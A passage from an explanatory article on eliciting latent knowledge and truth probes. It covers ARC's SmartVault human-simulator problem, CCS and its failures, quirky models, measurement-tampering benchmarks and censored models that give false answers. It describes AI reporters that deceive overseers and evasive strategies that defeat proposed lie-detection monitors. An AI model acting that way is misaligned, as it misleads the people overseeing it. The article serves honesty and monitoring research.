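| Knowledge and wording | Identical denials, some honest and some not | Whether the model can answer the question |

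In a test set, such examples show which label an existing probe follows, and in a training set they penalise a probe for following the unwanted label. The training set still needs ordinary statements as well. When a question demands the wrong answer, a true answer always disobeys the instruction, so a probe trained only on these questions could learn to detect disobedience. Ordinary statements prevent this because a true one does what the prompt asks.

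The number of conflicts matters too. Jayabahu calculates that if two labels agree on 95% of trials, a researcher needs about 500 trials to expect 25 disagreements. At 99% agreement the researcher needs about 2,500, and at 100% no number of trials is enough. Each set of conflicts rules out only the property it was built to oppose, as the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 showed.

Labelled examples where truth differs from a property that usually coincides with it are hardest to get where a lie detector would be most useful. If nobody has caught a model lying, there are no confirmed lies from it to train on, and where people are mistaken, they can't correctly label the examples that would separate the truth from human judgement.

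## The reporter that imitates human judgment

People decide which training statements count as true, so a probe can fit its labels by detecting what people would say about each statement. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report published by the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explored this problem through a thought experiment about a diamond. They asked how people could get honest answers from a model that understands some events better than they do.

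### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. Its owners can watch the diamond through a camera, but they don't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI system does it for them. The system relies on a predictor, which takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video people would judge to be good.

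Some of those sequences might produce a good video by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera, and people watching couldn't tell the difference. But to predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a robber has taken it, the predictor must account for the tampering. Its activations therefore carry information that the video lacks. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of extracting that information "eliciting latent knowledge".

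The simplest approach is to train a reporter, a component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal state. A truth probe is a very simple reporter. The training questions come from situations people fully understand, for example because a weak AI is running the vault and any tampering is obvious. Researchers hope the reporter will keep answering honestly when people can no longer follow what is happening.

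### Two reporters that give the same answers

To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which nodes depend directly on which, and probabilities describing each dependence. Given the values of some nodes, one can calculate the probability of each possible value of the others.

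The predictor takes the first part of the video and the actions as input, infers the other nodes in its Bayes net, and predicts the second part of the video. Its nodes might represent anything from the diamond's location to the voltage on a wire. A person who labels the training data has a different Bayes net. They see the actions and both parts of the video, infer the nodes of their own net, and use the relevant ones to answer the question.

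The direct translator works out the values of the person's nodes from the predictor's. Suppose the person has one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a node for each point in space, recording what is there. The translator searches the points for the diamond and picks the matching value for the person's node.

The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, then reasons about them as the person would. It works out what the person would believe after watching the video, while the translator works out what the person should believe given everything the predictor has inferred.

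| What happens | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | It is there | It is there | It is there |
| A robber takes it in full view | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A robber takes it after clumsy tampering | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A robber takes it after undetectable tampering | It is there | It is gone | It is there |

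If every training label is correct, the training set contains no examples like the last row. The two reporters then give the same answers on the training set and have the same loss, so the labels can't determine which one training produces.

If an example like the last row gets into the training set, the labellers will wrongly mark the diamond as present. The simulator reproduces this mistake because it models the labellers, while training penalises the translator for contradicting the label. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside, since even perfect labels don't determine whether training produces the translator or the simulator. They expect that a training method that favoured the translator on perfect labels would also tolerate a few errors. For instance, if 10,000 examples were enough to train the translator, the method could cope with an error rate well below one in 10,000.

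The translator can also be wrong. If a robber deceives the predictor as well, the translator will report that the diamond is safe. It is honest in the sense that it reports what the model has worked out, but its answers are only as accurate as the model's view.

### Reading or computing, and whose view

The original debate about probes was over whether a probe reads its answer from the activations or computes it. A separate question is whether that answer is the model's own view or a human's. Together, the two questions give four possible cases.

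| | The model's own view | A human's view |
|---|---|---|
| **The reporter reads a stored variable** | It reads the predictor's node for "the diamond is in the room" | It reads a variable for "a person would think the diamond is in the room" |
| **The reporter computes the answer** | It searches the predictor's map of the room for a diamond | It takes the predicted video and reasons about it as a person would |

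Tests that catch probes doing their own computation would penalise some honest reporters. Christiano and colleagues use the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, to illustrate how much computation honest translation might take. In their example, the predictor tracks individual cells, while people see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of moving and stationary objects.

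An honest translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object and search the grid for it, so its size and running time grow in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. A simulator only has to model how people expect objects to behave, and its size and running time grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the translator is harder to describe and slower to run than the simulator. A small probe could not do this translation. A probe large enough to do it could probably also memorise random labels, so it would have low selectivity, and a researcher might reject it for having learned the task.

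The opposite mistake is to accept a probe that reads a human opinion already stored in the model. In discussing interpretability research, Christiano and colleagues note that someone looking for the neuron that represents the diamond might find one that represents "human thinks there is a diamond". They add that a predictor needs a good model of human behaviour anyway, and that it seems "almost inevitable" that the reporter could reuse this model if the two are trained together. They still concentrate on a simulator that models people without this help, because that problem arises even if the predictor contains no model of people.

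For simple probes, the more serious problem is that the model may already store an estimate of what a person would judge. A linear probe computes one weighted sum, which is far too simple to simulate a person watching a video, so it can imitate human judgment only by reading that estimate.

### Do language models represent other people's beliefs?

Researchers have looked for such variables using false-belief stories, which psychologists devised to test whether children understand that other people can be mistaken. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories of this kind. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The model reads the story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk".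 If Noor missed the swap, the statement is true from her point of view and false for an "oracle" who knows everything in the story.

Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true for the oracle. When predicting whether it was true from Noor's point of view, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

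The model's answers also depended on these activations. Without intervention, the model correctly stated the character's belief in 33% of stories where the character was mistaken. Adding the direction for "true for the character, false for the oracle" raised this to 66%, while adding random directions left it at 33%. Adding the direction also lowered accuracy from 95% to 85% on stories where the character was right.

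Later work makes it less clear that models store a belief as a finished variable. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They copied small parts of the activations from one prompt into another and checked which colour the model then named. Changing one part affected answers about reality about as much as answers about Anna, which indicated that it held the colour without marking it as a belief or a fact. Other parts, where the model reads the question, determined whether the answer came from the belief or from reality. Steele and colleagues found this arrangement in three model families and concluded that the model rereads the value when a question calls for it.

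If models treat human opinion the same way, a probe at the end of a plain statement might not detect an opinion there until the prompt calls for one. But the experiments covered only short sentences with an explicit or easily inferred belief. A model that has to predict how a user will react may infer the user's opinion without being asked about it.

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that attention heads in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and that later heads retrieve the answer. The mechanism is not specific to minds, and the experiments included false photographs as well as false beliefs. A doctored video of the vault is also a representation that does not match the world, so a capable predictor might compute a similar signal for it.

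All of these experiments concern a character described in the prompt. The people who label truth datasets don't appear in the prompt, and there is less evidence that models represent what people in general would say. The closest evidence comes from Sturgeon and colleagues' study of role-play, which used historical falsehoods. A linear probe was 95.2% accurate at distinguishing falsehoods that people of an era believed from falsehoods they would have rejected. The truth probe gave the two groups similar average scores, −1.10 and −0.97, compared with 0.41 for statements that were accepted then and are still true. The two probes' directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of −0.003.

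So the activations contain something that correlates with past opinion but has little effect on the truth probe's scores. A probe could be detecting a difference in how the two groups were written rather than opinion itself. A language model wrote both groups, but its instructions for one asked for superseded theories and genuine misconceptions, and its instructions for the other asked for items such as invented historical events. The truth probe's scores are also little evidence about whether it tracks present opinion. Informed people today reject both groups, so a probe that tracked their opinion would give both low scores too.

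### How a stored human opinion would score on the tests

Christiano and colleagues do not apply selectivity, description length or erasure tests to reporters, but much of the result follows from how the tests are defined. The scores given here are predictions from those definitions, not measurements. Suppose a model stores both its own view of each statement and an estimate of what a typical labeller would say, each in a form that a linear probe can read. Labellers judge 1,000 statements and get 20 wrong. The model's own view is always right, and its estimate always matches the labellers' judgments. One probe reads the model's view, and the other reads the estimate.

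**Selectivity.** The probe that reads the model's view agrees with 98% of the labels, and the one that reads human opinion agrees with all of them. Both are linear probes on the same activations, so they get the same control score. If that score is 60%, their selectivities are 38 and 40 points. The test slightly favours the probe that reads human opinion, because the labels used to measure accuracy contain the labellers' mistakes. Comparing the probes with ones trained on an untrained network wouldn't help either, since a network with random weights has learned nothing about human opinion.

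**Description length.** A code that relies on the model's view has to correct the labellers' 20 mistakes. The best it can do is to give the label that matches the model's view a probability of 0.98 each time. The 980 matching labels then cost 0.029 bits each and the 20 others cost 5.64 bits each:

980 × 0.029 + 20 × 5.64 ≈ 141 bits

The simulator, the probe that reads human opinion, predicts every label, including the mistakes, so encoding the labels with it takes almost no bits. If describing the translator takes *K*ₜ bits and describing the simulator takes *K*ₛ, the total description lengths are *K*ₜ + 141 bits for the translator and about *K*ₛ bits for the simulator. Choosing the shorter total therefore selects the simulator unless it takes over 141 bits more to describe than the translator.

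A simulator that had to model human reasoning from scratch would surely take more than that to specify, and at this error rate the test might well reject it in favour of a simple translator. But when the model stores both answers, each probe only needs a direction in the same activations. Either probe could then take more to specify, depending on how clearly the model represents each variable.

The translator's penalty depends on how many labels there are and whether the mistakes are predictable. If a labeller presses the wrong key by accident, the simulator can't predict the mistake any better than the translator can. The table gives the bits needed to encode the labels, excluding those needed to describe the probe.

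| Labels | Mistakes | Mistakes the simulator predicts | Translator | Simulator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 141.4 | 0 | 141.4 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 141.4 | 80.8 | 60.6 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 141.4 | 141.4 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 1,414.4 | 0 | 1,414.4 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 14.7 | 0 | 14.7 |

At a constant error rate, the penalty grows in proportion to the number of labels, while the number of bits needed to describe a direction grows much more slowly. Collecting more labels of the same quality therefore makes the problem worse. Better labels help, because a single predictable mistake in 10,000 labels adds only about 15 bits to the translator's penalty. With no mistakes, only the difference between *K*ₜ and *K*ₛ remains, and it is not guaranteed to favour the translator.

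In an erasure test, a researcher deletes the direction a probe reads and checks whether the model's output changes. A probe that reads the model's estimate of human opinion should pass. Language models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote, and people tend to write what they believe, so an estimate of human opinion should help with the predictions. The probe would fail only if the model stored the estimate without using it. Passing would show that the model uses what the probe reads, but not whether the probe reads human opinion or the model's own knowledge.

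LEACE and similar methods erase whatever varies with the labels, so they remove both the model's view and human opinion if the two agree on the labelled statements. If performance then falls, the researcher can't tell which of the two the model was using.

To test transfer, a researcher might train the probe on statements about cities and then test it on arithmetic, Spanish translations and negated statements. People know the answers to all of these, so a probe that imitates human judgment should do well on every test. The same applies to many of the tests that separate truth from other properties. When a quiz rewards wrong answers, or a character thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, an informed person who reads the whole prompt still knows the right answer. These tests can show that a probe doesn't follow likelihood or a character's belief, but a probe that follows informed human opinion would pass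 them.

If someone could check the 1,000 statements against the truth, they would find the human-opinion probe 98% accurate. Its errors would be on the 20 statements that the labellers got wrong, which are the cases where a SmartVault owner most needs help.

### Might the truth be easier to find?

A model may represent truth more simply or more prominently than human opinion, in which case probes would tend to find the truth. One reason to expect this is that a person's belief about the diamond depends on both where it is and what the person could see, so the model may have to determine the facts first. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar intuition, that a translator only has to find each human concept in the predictor, while a simulator needs a model of how a person reasons. But they point out that translation could get harder without limit as the predictor grows, while the difficulty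 of simulating a person stays the same.

The facts aren't always settled before people's beliefs about them, either. In one of their examples, a robber makes sure that the camera will always show the diamond and will steal it only if nobody can find out. From then on, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may or may not take it.

For a linear probe, a simple model makes the disagreement precise. Let *m* be +1 if the model's view is that a statement is true and −1 if not, and let *s* be +1 or −1 according to what people would say. If the model stores the two along directions *v* and *u*, which have length one and are at right angles, the activations are

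*h* = *μ* + *bm* *v* + *as* *u*

where *μ* is an average, and *b* and *a* are the strengths of the two signals. When *m* and *s* agree on every training statement, a probe that uses the difference of averages has the direction 2(*bv* + *au*), a mixture of both. On a statement that people wrongly believe, *m* is −1 and *s* is +1, and the probe's score relative to the average is

2(*a*² − *b*²)

When people and the model disagree, the probe's output matches the human judgment if *a* is larger and the model's own view if *b* is larger. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, the score is 26 for a statement that people and the model both judge true and 10 for the one that people mistakenly believe, so the probe classifies both statements as true.

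Labelling mistakes affect some training methods much more than others. If 2% of the labels are wrong, with mistakes in both directions equally common, the model's view contributes 0.96*b* to the difference of averages instead of *b*. The probe still follows the model's view as long as *b* exceeds *a* by slightly over 2%. But if logistic regression runs without a penalty on large weights until it fits every label, a single labelling mistake in this noise-free picture is enough to make it converge on *u* and ignore the model's view, however large *b* is. Real activations are noisier, and researchers usually stop earlier or penalise large weights, so an actual probe would probably behave somewhere between these two cases.

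The reply therefore amounts to claiming that *b* is larger than *a*, and some findings seem to support it. Zhu and colleagues found the oracle's view in many more heads than the character's. Steele and colleagues note that Bortoletto and colleagues reported in 2024 that the oracle's view appears in the earliest layers and the character's only at intermediate depth. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that representations of the oracle's view are fairly stable, while those of other people's beliefs change with irrelevant changes to the prompt.

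None of these comparisons separates the truth from a labeller's opinion. The oracle's view of Noor's pitcher is what anyone who read the whole story would conclude, including the people who label datasets. The findings show that the reader's view is more prominent than Noor's, as we would expect if the model mainly tracked what an informed reader thinks. Mistral-7B was also poor at the task, so it may have represented Noor's belief weakly because it had barely worked out what she believed. Newer models are better at it. Steele and colleagues found that the ability to infer a character's belief from what the character saw emerged between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors.

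The sycophancy data that Ying and colleagues collected come closer, because they separate a user's opinion from the model's own. In the honest examples, the user prefers the answer the model had already given. In the sycophantic ones, the user prefers a different answer and the model goes along with it. The model's reply matches the user's opinion in both kinds of example, so a probe that followed the user would get an AUROC of 0.5, while one that followed the model's original view should get close to 1. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored about 0.55, which is consistent with following the user, but a probe that found nothing useful in these conversations would also score about 0.5. One user's opinion is also not the same as what informed people in general think.

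Better evidence for the reply would come from questions that experts confidently get wrong and the model can be shown to get right, for example by correctly predicting a measurement that experts would not expect. A researcher could train one probe on the correct answers and another on the experts' answers, then compare their description lengths. If the correct answers had the shorter description length, and a probe trained only on ordinary human-labelled statements also agreed with them, that would support the view that truth is easier to find. The comparison would have to cover models of increasing capability, since Christiano and colleagues expect translation to become harder as models grow. Popular misconceptions are much easier to collect, but experts already know the right answers to those, so a probe could pass by reading expert opinion.

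## Ways of separating truth from human judgment

Researchers can separate truth from obedience, or from a character's belief, by adding training examples on which the two differ. This doesn't work for separating truth from informed human judgment, because someone would have to correctly label the questions that people get wrong. Some proposals therefore penalise the reporter for features that a human simulator should have. Others use no human labels, or test whether a probe trained on questions people can answer also works on questions they can't.

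### Penalties on the reporter

If the labels contain no mistakes, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss, so even a small extra penalty on the simulator would decide which one training produces. Christiano and colleagues considered five such penalties. For each, they looked for a possible predictor with which training would still produce the simulator. Such a counterexample shows that the penalty can't guarantee an honest reporter, though it might still work on a real model.

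The first approach is to penalise complexity, using a measure similar to description length. This favours the translator only if the predictor is small enough. Even a translator that answers just one question, such as how many people are in a room, can become very complex. If the predictor represents the room as physical fields, the translator has to identify atoms, then molecules, then solid bodies before it can count people.

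Penalizing computation time is more promising. To answer even one question, the simulator has to reason through the person's whole model, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already inferred. Limiting the reporter's time is like limiting the family of probes when measuring usable information. The penalty fails if the training questions require only easy reasoning, because the simulator's computation time is then fixed and a large enough predictor makes the translator slower. Harder questions help only if the translator can answer them quickly. For example, neither reporter could decrypt an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues left open whether someone could build a dataset on which the translator is reliably faster.

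Christiano and colleagues also suggested penalizing each reporter for all the computation behind the activations it reads, as well as for its own. Suppose a robber hides a theft behind a fake screen, which rips long afterwards. A translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed that it will happen, while a simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the video will give the robber away, so the penalty favors the translator. Researchers do something similar when they prefer probes on earlier layers. The penalty fails if the robber steals only when nobody can find out, because the predictor can then compute what people will believe before it computes what happens.

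A translator also depends on how one particular predictor stores its concepts, whereas a simulator needs only the video and the actions. Researchers could therefore penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. The comparison with randomised networks uses similar reasoning, except that researchers retrain the probe on each randomised copy. A simulator could avoid the penalty by checking for the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it finds a different one. This check takes little space if the predictor has a short description, as a physics simulation can, however many atoms it tracks.

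The last penalty is for inconsistency. Two situations may look almost the same on video, with obvious tampering in one and undetectable tampering in the other. A simulator reports tampering only in the first, and people might notice a pattern of such answers. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence criterion is a similar test. Christiano and colleagues argue that a dishonest reporter could learn to satisfy whatever consistency checks people can apply, and that the effort this takes depends mostly on the people, not on the size of the predictor. They call this argument far from watertight.

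Most of these penalties don't help with linear probes, because a linear probe can imitate human judgment only by reading an estimate of it that the model already stores. A probe that reads this estimate has as many parameters and takes as long to run as one that reads the model's own estimate of the truth, and neither works on a different network. Penalizing inconsistency does little either, because informed human opinion is mostly consistent. Only the penalty on later computation might still help, provided the model computes what is true in an earlier layer than what people think.

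### The 2022 prize proposals

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas, received 197 proposals, and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 each. Its *ELK prize results* groups the proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them. The table gives five of the groups, each with the probing test it most resembles.

| Proposal | Simulator that would pass | Similar probing test |
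|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that change with the predictor's state even when the video stays the same | One that uses the state as a random seed to pick a situation a person would think possible | Conditional probing, with the video as the baseline |
| Reject reporters that are easy to turn into predictors of human behaviour | One with workings so scrambled that nobody can adapt it | Comparing a truth probe with a probe for human opinion |
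| Let the reporter read only a few activations | One that reads the few that settle what people will believe | Limiting the size of the probe |
| Edit the predictor's state until one answer changes, then check whether the other answers still make sense | One that treats the edit as a coded instruction and answers as a person who accepted it would | Adding or erasing a direction |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | One that takes over only for the predictor's newest method of prediction | Applying a frozen probe to later versions of a model |

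The largest group of prizes went to proposals that reward a reporter for helping another AI system with a task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. Honest answers should help because they describe the predictor's state in a simple form. But a dishonest reporter could pass on even more information by using its answers as a code. For example, people can't check what is happening on the dark side of the moon, so a reporter could answer questions about it in whatever way carries the most information.

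Another prize-winning idea was to require similar answers for similar predictor states. For example, a robber might raise a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The translator's answers hardly change between the ninth attempt and the tenth, but the simulator switches from "gone" to "there". The idea fails if the predictor stores the world as a list of sentences, because adding the word "not" then changes its state only slightly but greatly changes what it represents. Negated statements also caused problems for real truth probes.

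Nobody has shown that training would produce any of these evasive simulators, and some of them look far-fetched. But the Alignment Research Center wanted a method that works however the predictor reasons, so even a far-fetched counterexample is enough to rule out a proposed method. In the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%.

### Learning without labels

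A probe trained on human labels may learn human mistakes, so one approach is to train without those labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains linear probes using only the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

CCS turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and runs both through the model. From each "Yes" text's activations it subtracts the average over all the "Yes" texts, and it does the same for the "No" texts. This makes it harder for the probe to rely on the last word. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

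(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow a probe that always answers 0.5. The second term is zero only if one of the probabilities is zero, so it penalises that probe. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and 1 and 0 give a loss of 0. The probe answers "Yes" if the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ is above 0.5.

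A probe that gives every false text a probability of 1 and every true text a probability of 0 also has no loss. CCS can therefore sort texts into two groups, but it can't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues chose the assignment that gave the higher accuracy on the test set, so their scores depend on labels for that choice.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after an adjustment that made both possible answers equally common. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so in that model, at least, the probe wasn't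 just reading the answer the model was about to give.

### Why consistency is not enough

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy their loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. Take a feature *h* that is 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if not. Let the probe output *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The loss is then

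(*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*)))² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0 + 0

and the probe's answer to every question is *h*. A second theorem covers probes with imperfect scores. Given any probe and any other way of sorting the questions, replace *p* with 1 − *p* for both texts wherever the two disagree. With a version of the loss that treats high and low probabilities alike, the new probe has exactly the same loss as the old one and sorts the questions in the new way.

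The theorems show that such probes exist, but a linear probe might not be able to compute the feature from the activations. Cover's count suggests that it often can if the activation vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are training texts. With large enough weights, the probe's loss can then get arbitrarily close to zero. Which feature the probe learns depends on the details of training, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it was usually the most prominent one.

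Researchers added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of prompts about film reviews. On Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, methods that learn without labels then identified the reviews' sentiment 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Many contrast-consistent search (CCS) probes instead identified which word had been added, and did so every time.

In the next experiment, the prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included her opinion on whether the review was positive or negative, which was chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the actual sentiment poorly. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, gave an equally clear result only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

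The probe may only detect whether two words match, though it looks like a human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues point out this simpler explanation. Each text ends with "positive" or "negative", and so does the sentence about Alice. The two words match in exactly one text of each pair, so detecting a match also satisfies the consistency condition.

Word matching explains less in a third experiment, where Alice never gave an opinion on the text being classified. The prompt showed her classifying texts by topic and explained that she always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer for texts about companies, while still doing well on other topics. The rest gave the right answer, as did most probes trained with other unsupervised methods. A probe can therefore learn a character's implied opinion, but this happened much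 less reliably here.

CCS also agreed closely with a method that ignores consistency and takes the direction along which the two texts' activations differ most, so consistency may have contributed little to the original results. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) starts from the same problem. CCS removes the most prominent difference between the texts, their wording, but the next most prominent difference may not reflect the model's knowledge.

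If a model stores both its own view and human judgment, and the two mostly agree, its activations vary most along a mixture of the two directions. On a question that people get wrong, this mixture follows whichever signal is stronger, as does a probe built from the difference between the averages of labelled examples. Training without labels protects a probe from labelling mistakes, but it doesn't make the model's own view more prominent.

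Farquhar and colleagues expect further consistency conditions to have the same problem, because another person's beliefs are about as consistent as the model's own. They add that a model trained on internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many groups, so it might also be impractical to list the candidates and pick out the model's own view.

### From easy questions to hard ones

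People can still supply reliable labels for easy questions. Mallen and colleagues built their "quirky" models partly to find out whether probes trained on such labels also work on harder questions. They fine-tuned eight language models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on 12 kinds of question each, training them to answer correctly for Alice and make systematic mistakes for Bob. In the hardest test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's prompts and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. For addition, they defined difficulty as the size of the smaller of the two numbers.

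They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovered:

(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. On the hard questions, the ceiling averaged 0.87 and the floor 0.53. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of texts like those in CCS, reached 0.79, which is the 75% recovery mentioned earlier.

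Probes on later layers were less reliable, so Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer whose AUROC was at least 95% as far above chance as the best layer's. This is a practical method similar to the penalty on later computation, and it needs no labels from Bob's prompts.

CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, Bob's included. Methods without labels are attractive mainly because they can learn from questions nobody can answer, but including those questions made CCS worse here.

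### Do artificial mistakes resemble human ones?

Bob's mistakes follow simple rules. The table lists four of these rules, with the floor and ceiling on hard questions and the share of the gap between them that the best overall method recovered.

| Question | Bob's rule | Floor | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Yes if its longitude is above zero | 0.53 | 0.87 | 92% |
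| Is this review positive? | Yes if it contains a word from a list of positive words | 0.69 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Decide by whether the second contains a negation | 0.65 | 0.97 | 86% |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes if it is the region's largest city | 0.89 | 0.93 | Too small a gap to measure |

Of the four rules, the one about capitals is most like a human mistake, since people often take the largest city for the capital. Nobody judges a city's hemisphere by its longitude. But the capitals rule was hard for the models to learn, so the floor is almost as high as the ceiling, and we can learn little from the result about how a probe would handle that mistake.

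A more important difference from real human labels is that Alice's answers are correct even on questions that Bob's rule gets wrong, so the training data contain cases where truth and Bob's judgment conflict. A probe that read Bob's judgment would have done badly in training. Human labellers can't supply such cases for their own blind spots. A closer imitation of human labelling would train the probe only on questions where Alice and Bob agree, then test it on questions where they differ.

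Mallen and colleagues ran one experiment with a fallible labeller. They trained probes on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts and tested them on Alice's prompts, where the models answer correctly. The probes didn't switch to the correct answers along with the models. Mallen and colleagues see this as evidence that a model can represent an answer independently of who is asking. The result also points to a risk in relying on human labels, because a probe may keep repeating systematic mistakes in the labels even where the model itself gets the answer right.

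A monitor could flag untrusted cases instead of trying to read the truth in them. Mallen and colleagues recorded the scores that probes at every layer gave to Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new example's scores lay from the usual pattern. On hard questions, this separated Bob's prompts from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector did much worse on questions about capitals, where the models behaved similarly for both characters, so the different name can't fully explain the result. However, an unusual pattern shows only that the model is working differently, which doesn't mean that people would be wrong about the answer.

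Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, used a design closer to the SmartVault. They trained models to predict measurements used to judge an outcome, as the SmartVault's camera is used to judge whether the diamond is present. They then trained probes only on examples where the measurements matched the outcome, and tested whether the probes could still predict the outcome when the measurements were misleading. The probes' training labels therefore fit both the outcome and the measurements, just as labels fit both truth and human judgment when people label only what they understand. Mallen and colleagues object that these models never had to learn the true outcome. A probe could therefore fail because the model doesn't know the answer, even if probes can extract knowledge that a model does have.

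### Models that censor what they know

Researchers can now study models that give false answers despite knowing better without having to build them. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong. The models often give false answers about these topics but occasionally give correct ones, so they must have the information. The test has 90 questions and over 1,500 facts, which the researchers collected from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, and checked with another.

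Several methods drew out more of the censored facts, though none eliminated false answers. Over ten attempts per question, answers from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking included 26% of the facts by default and 73% after fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics. Filling the prompt with earlier questions and answers also worked, even when they were ordinary chat. Some of these methods may therefore work by disrupting the censorship rather than by making the model more honest.

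Casademunt and colleagues trained linear probes to detect false answers, using a method similar to that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The training data consisted of 306 pairs, in which the same statement appeared once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. They also asked the models to judge their own answers as if another model had written them, which was almost as accurate as asking GPT-4.1-mini. The probes did about as well as this self-judging on the 8B model, but worse on Qwen3-32B.

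The probes' training data contained nothing about Chinese politics, so their success is good evidence that the models represent something about truth on topics they censor. But the test was not fully independent, because the researchers chose the wording of the instructions and the layer partly based on how well the probes did on ten other censored questions.

This real censorship creates a conflict between what a model says and what it knows. A probe that followed the opinion of informed people would still pass, because they can look up what happened in Tiananmen Square. To test for human blind spots, a researcher could collect labels from people who had read only the official account, using only topics on which that account is correct. A probe trained on those labels could learn either the truth or the official account, and testing it on the censored topics would show which.

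### Describing the evaluator during training

A researcher can tell the model about human mistakes in the feedback instead of removing them. In evaluation-conditioned training, each training prompt describes the evaluator whose feedback follows. After training, the researcher describes in the prompt a better evaluator than any the model has encountered, hoping it will answer to suit that evaluator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a way to use a model's own idea of an ideal evaluator.

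Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on political articles with a progressive or conservative slant, with each prompt labelled with the slant of its article. When the model was then asked for unbiased articles, an automated judge rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. Before fine-tuning, the original model scored 82.0%, so the labels limited the damage from slanted data but didn't make the model fairer than it was before.

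The other experiment is closer to eliciting knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to tell a user whether the user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. If the answer was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for rejecting it and *s* for accepting it. The prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was, based on *s*. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and in the test the prompt described an evaluator with *s* = 0.

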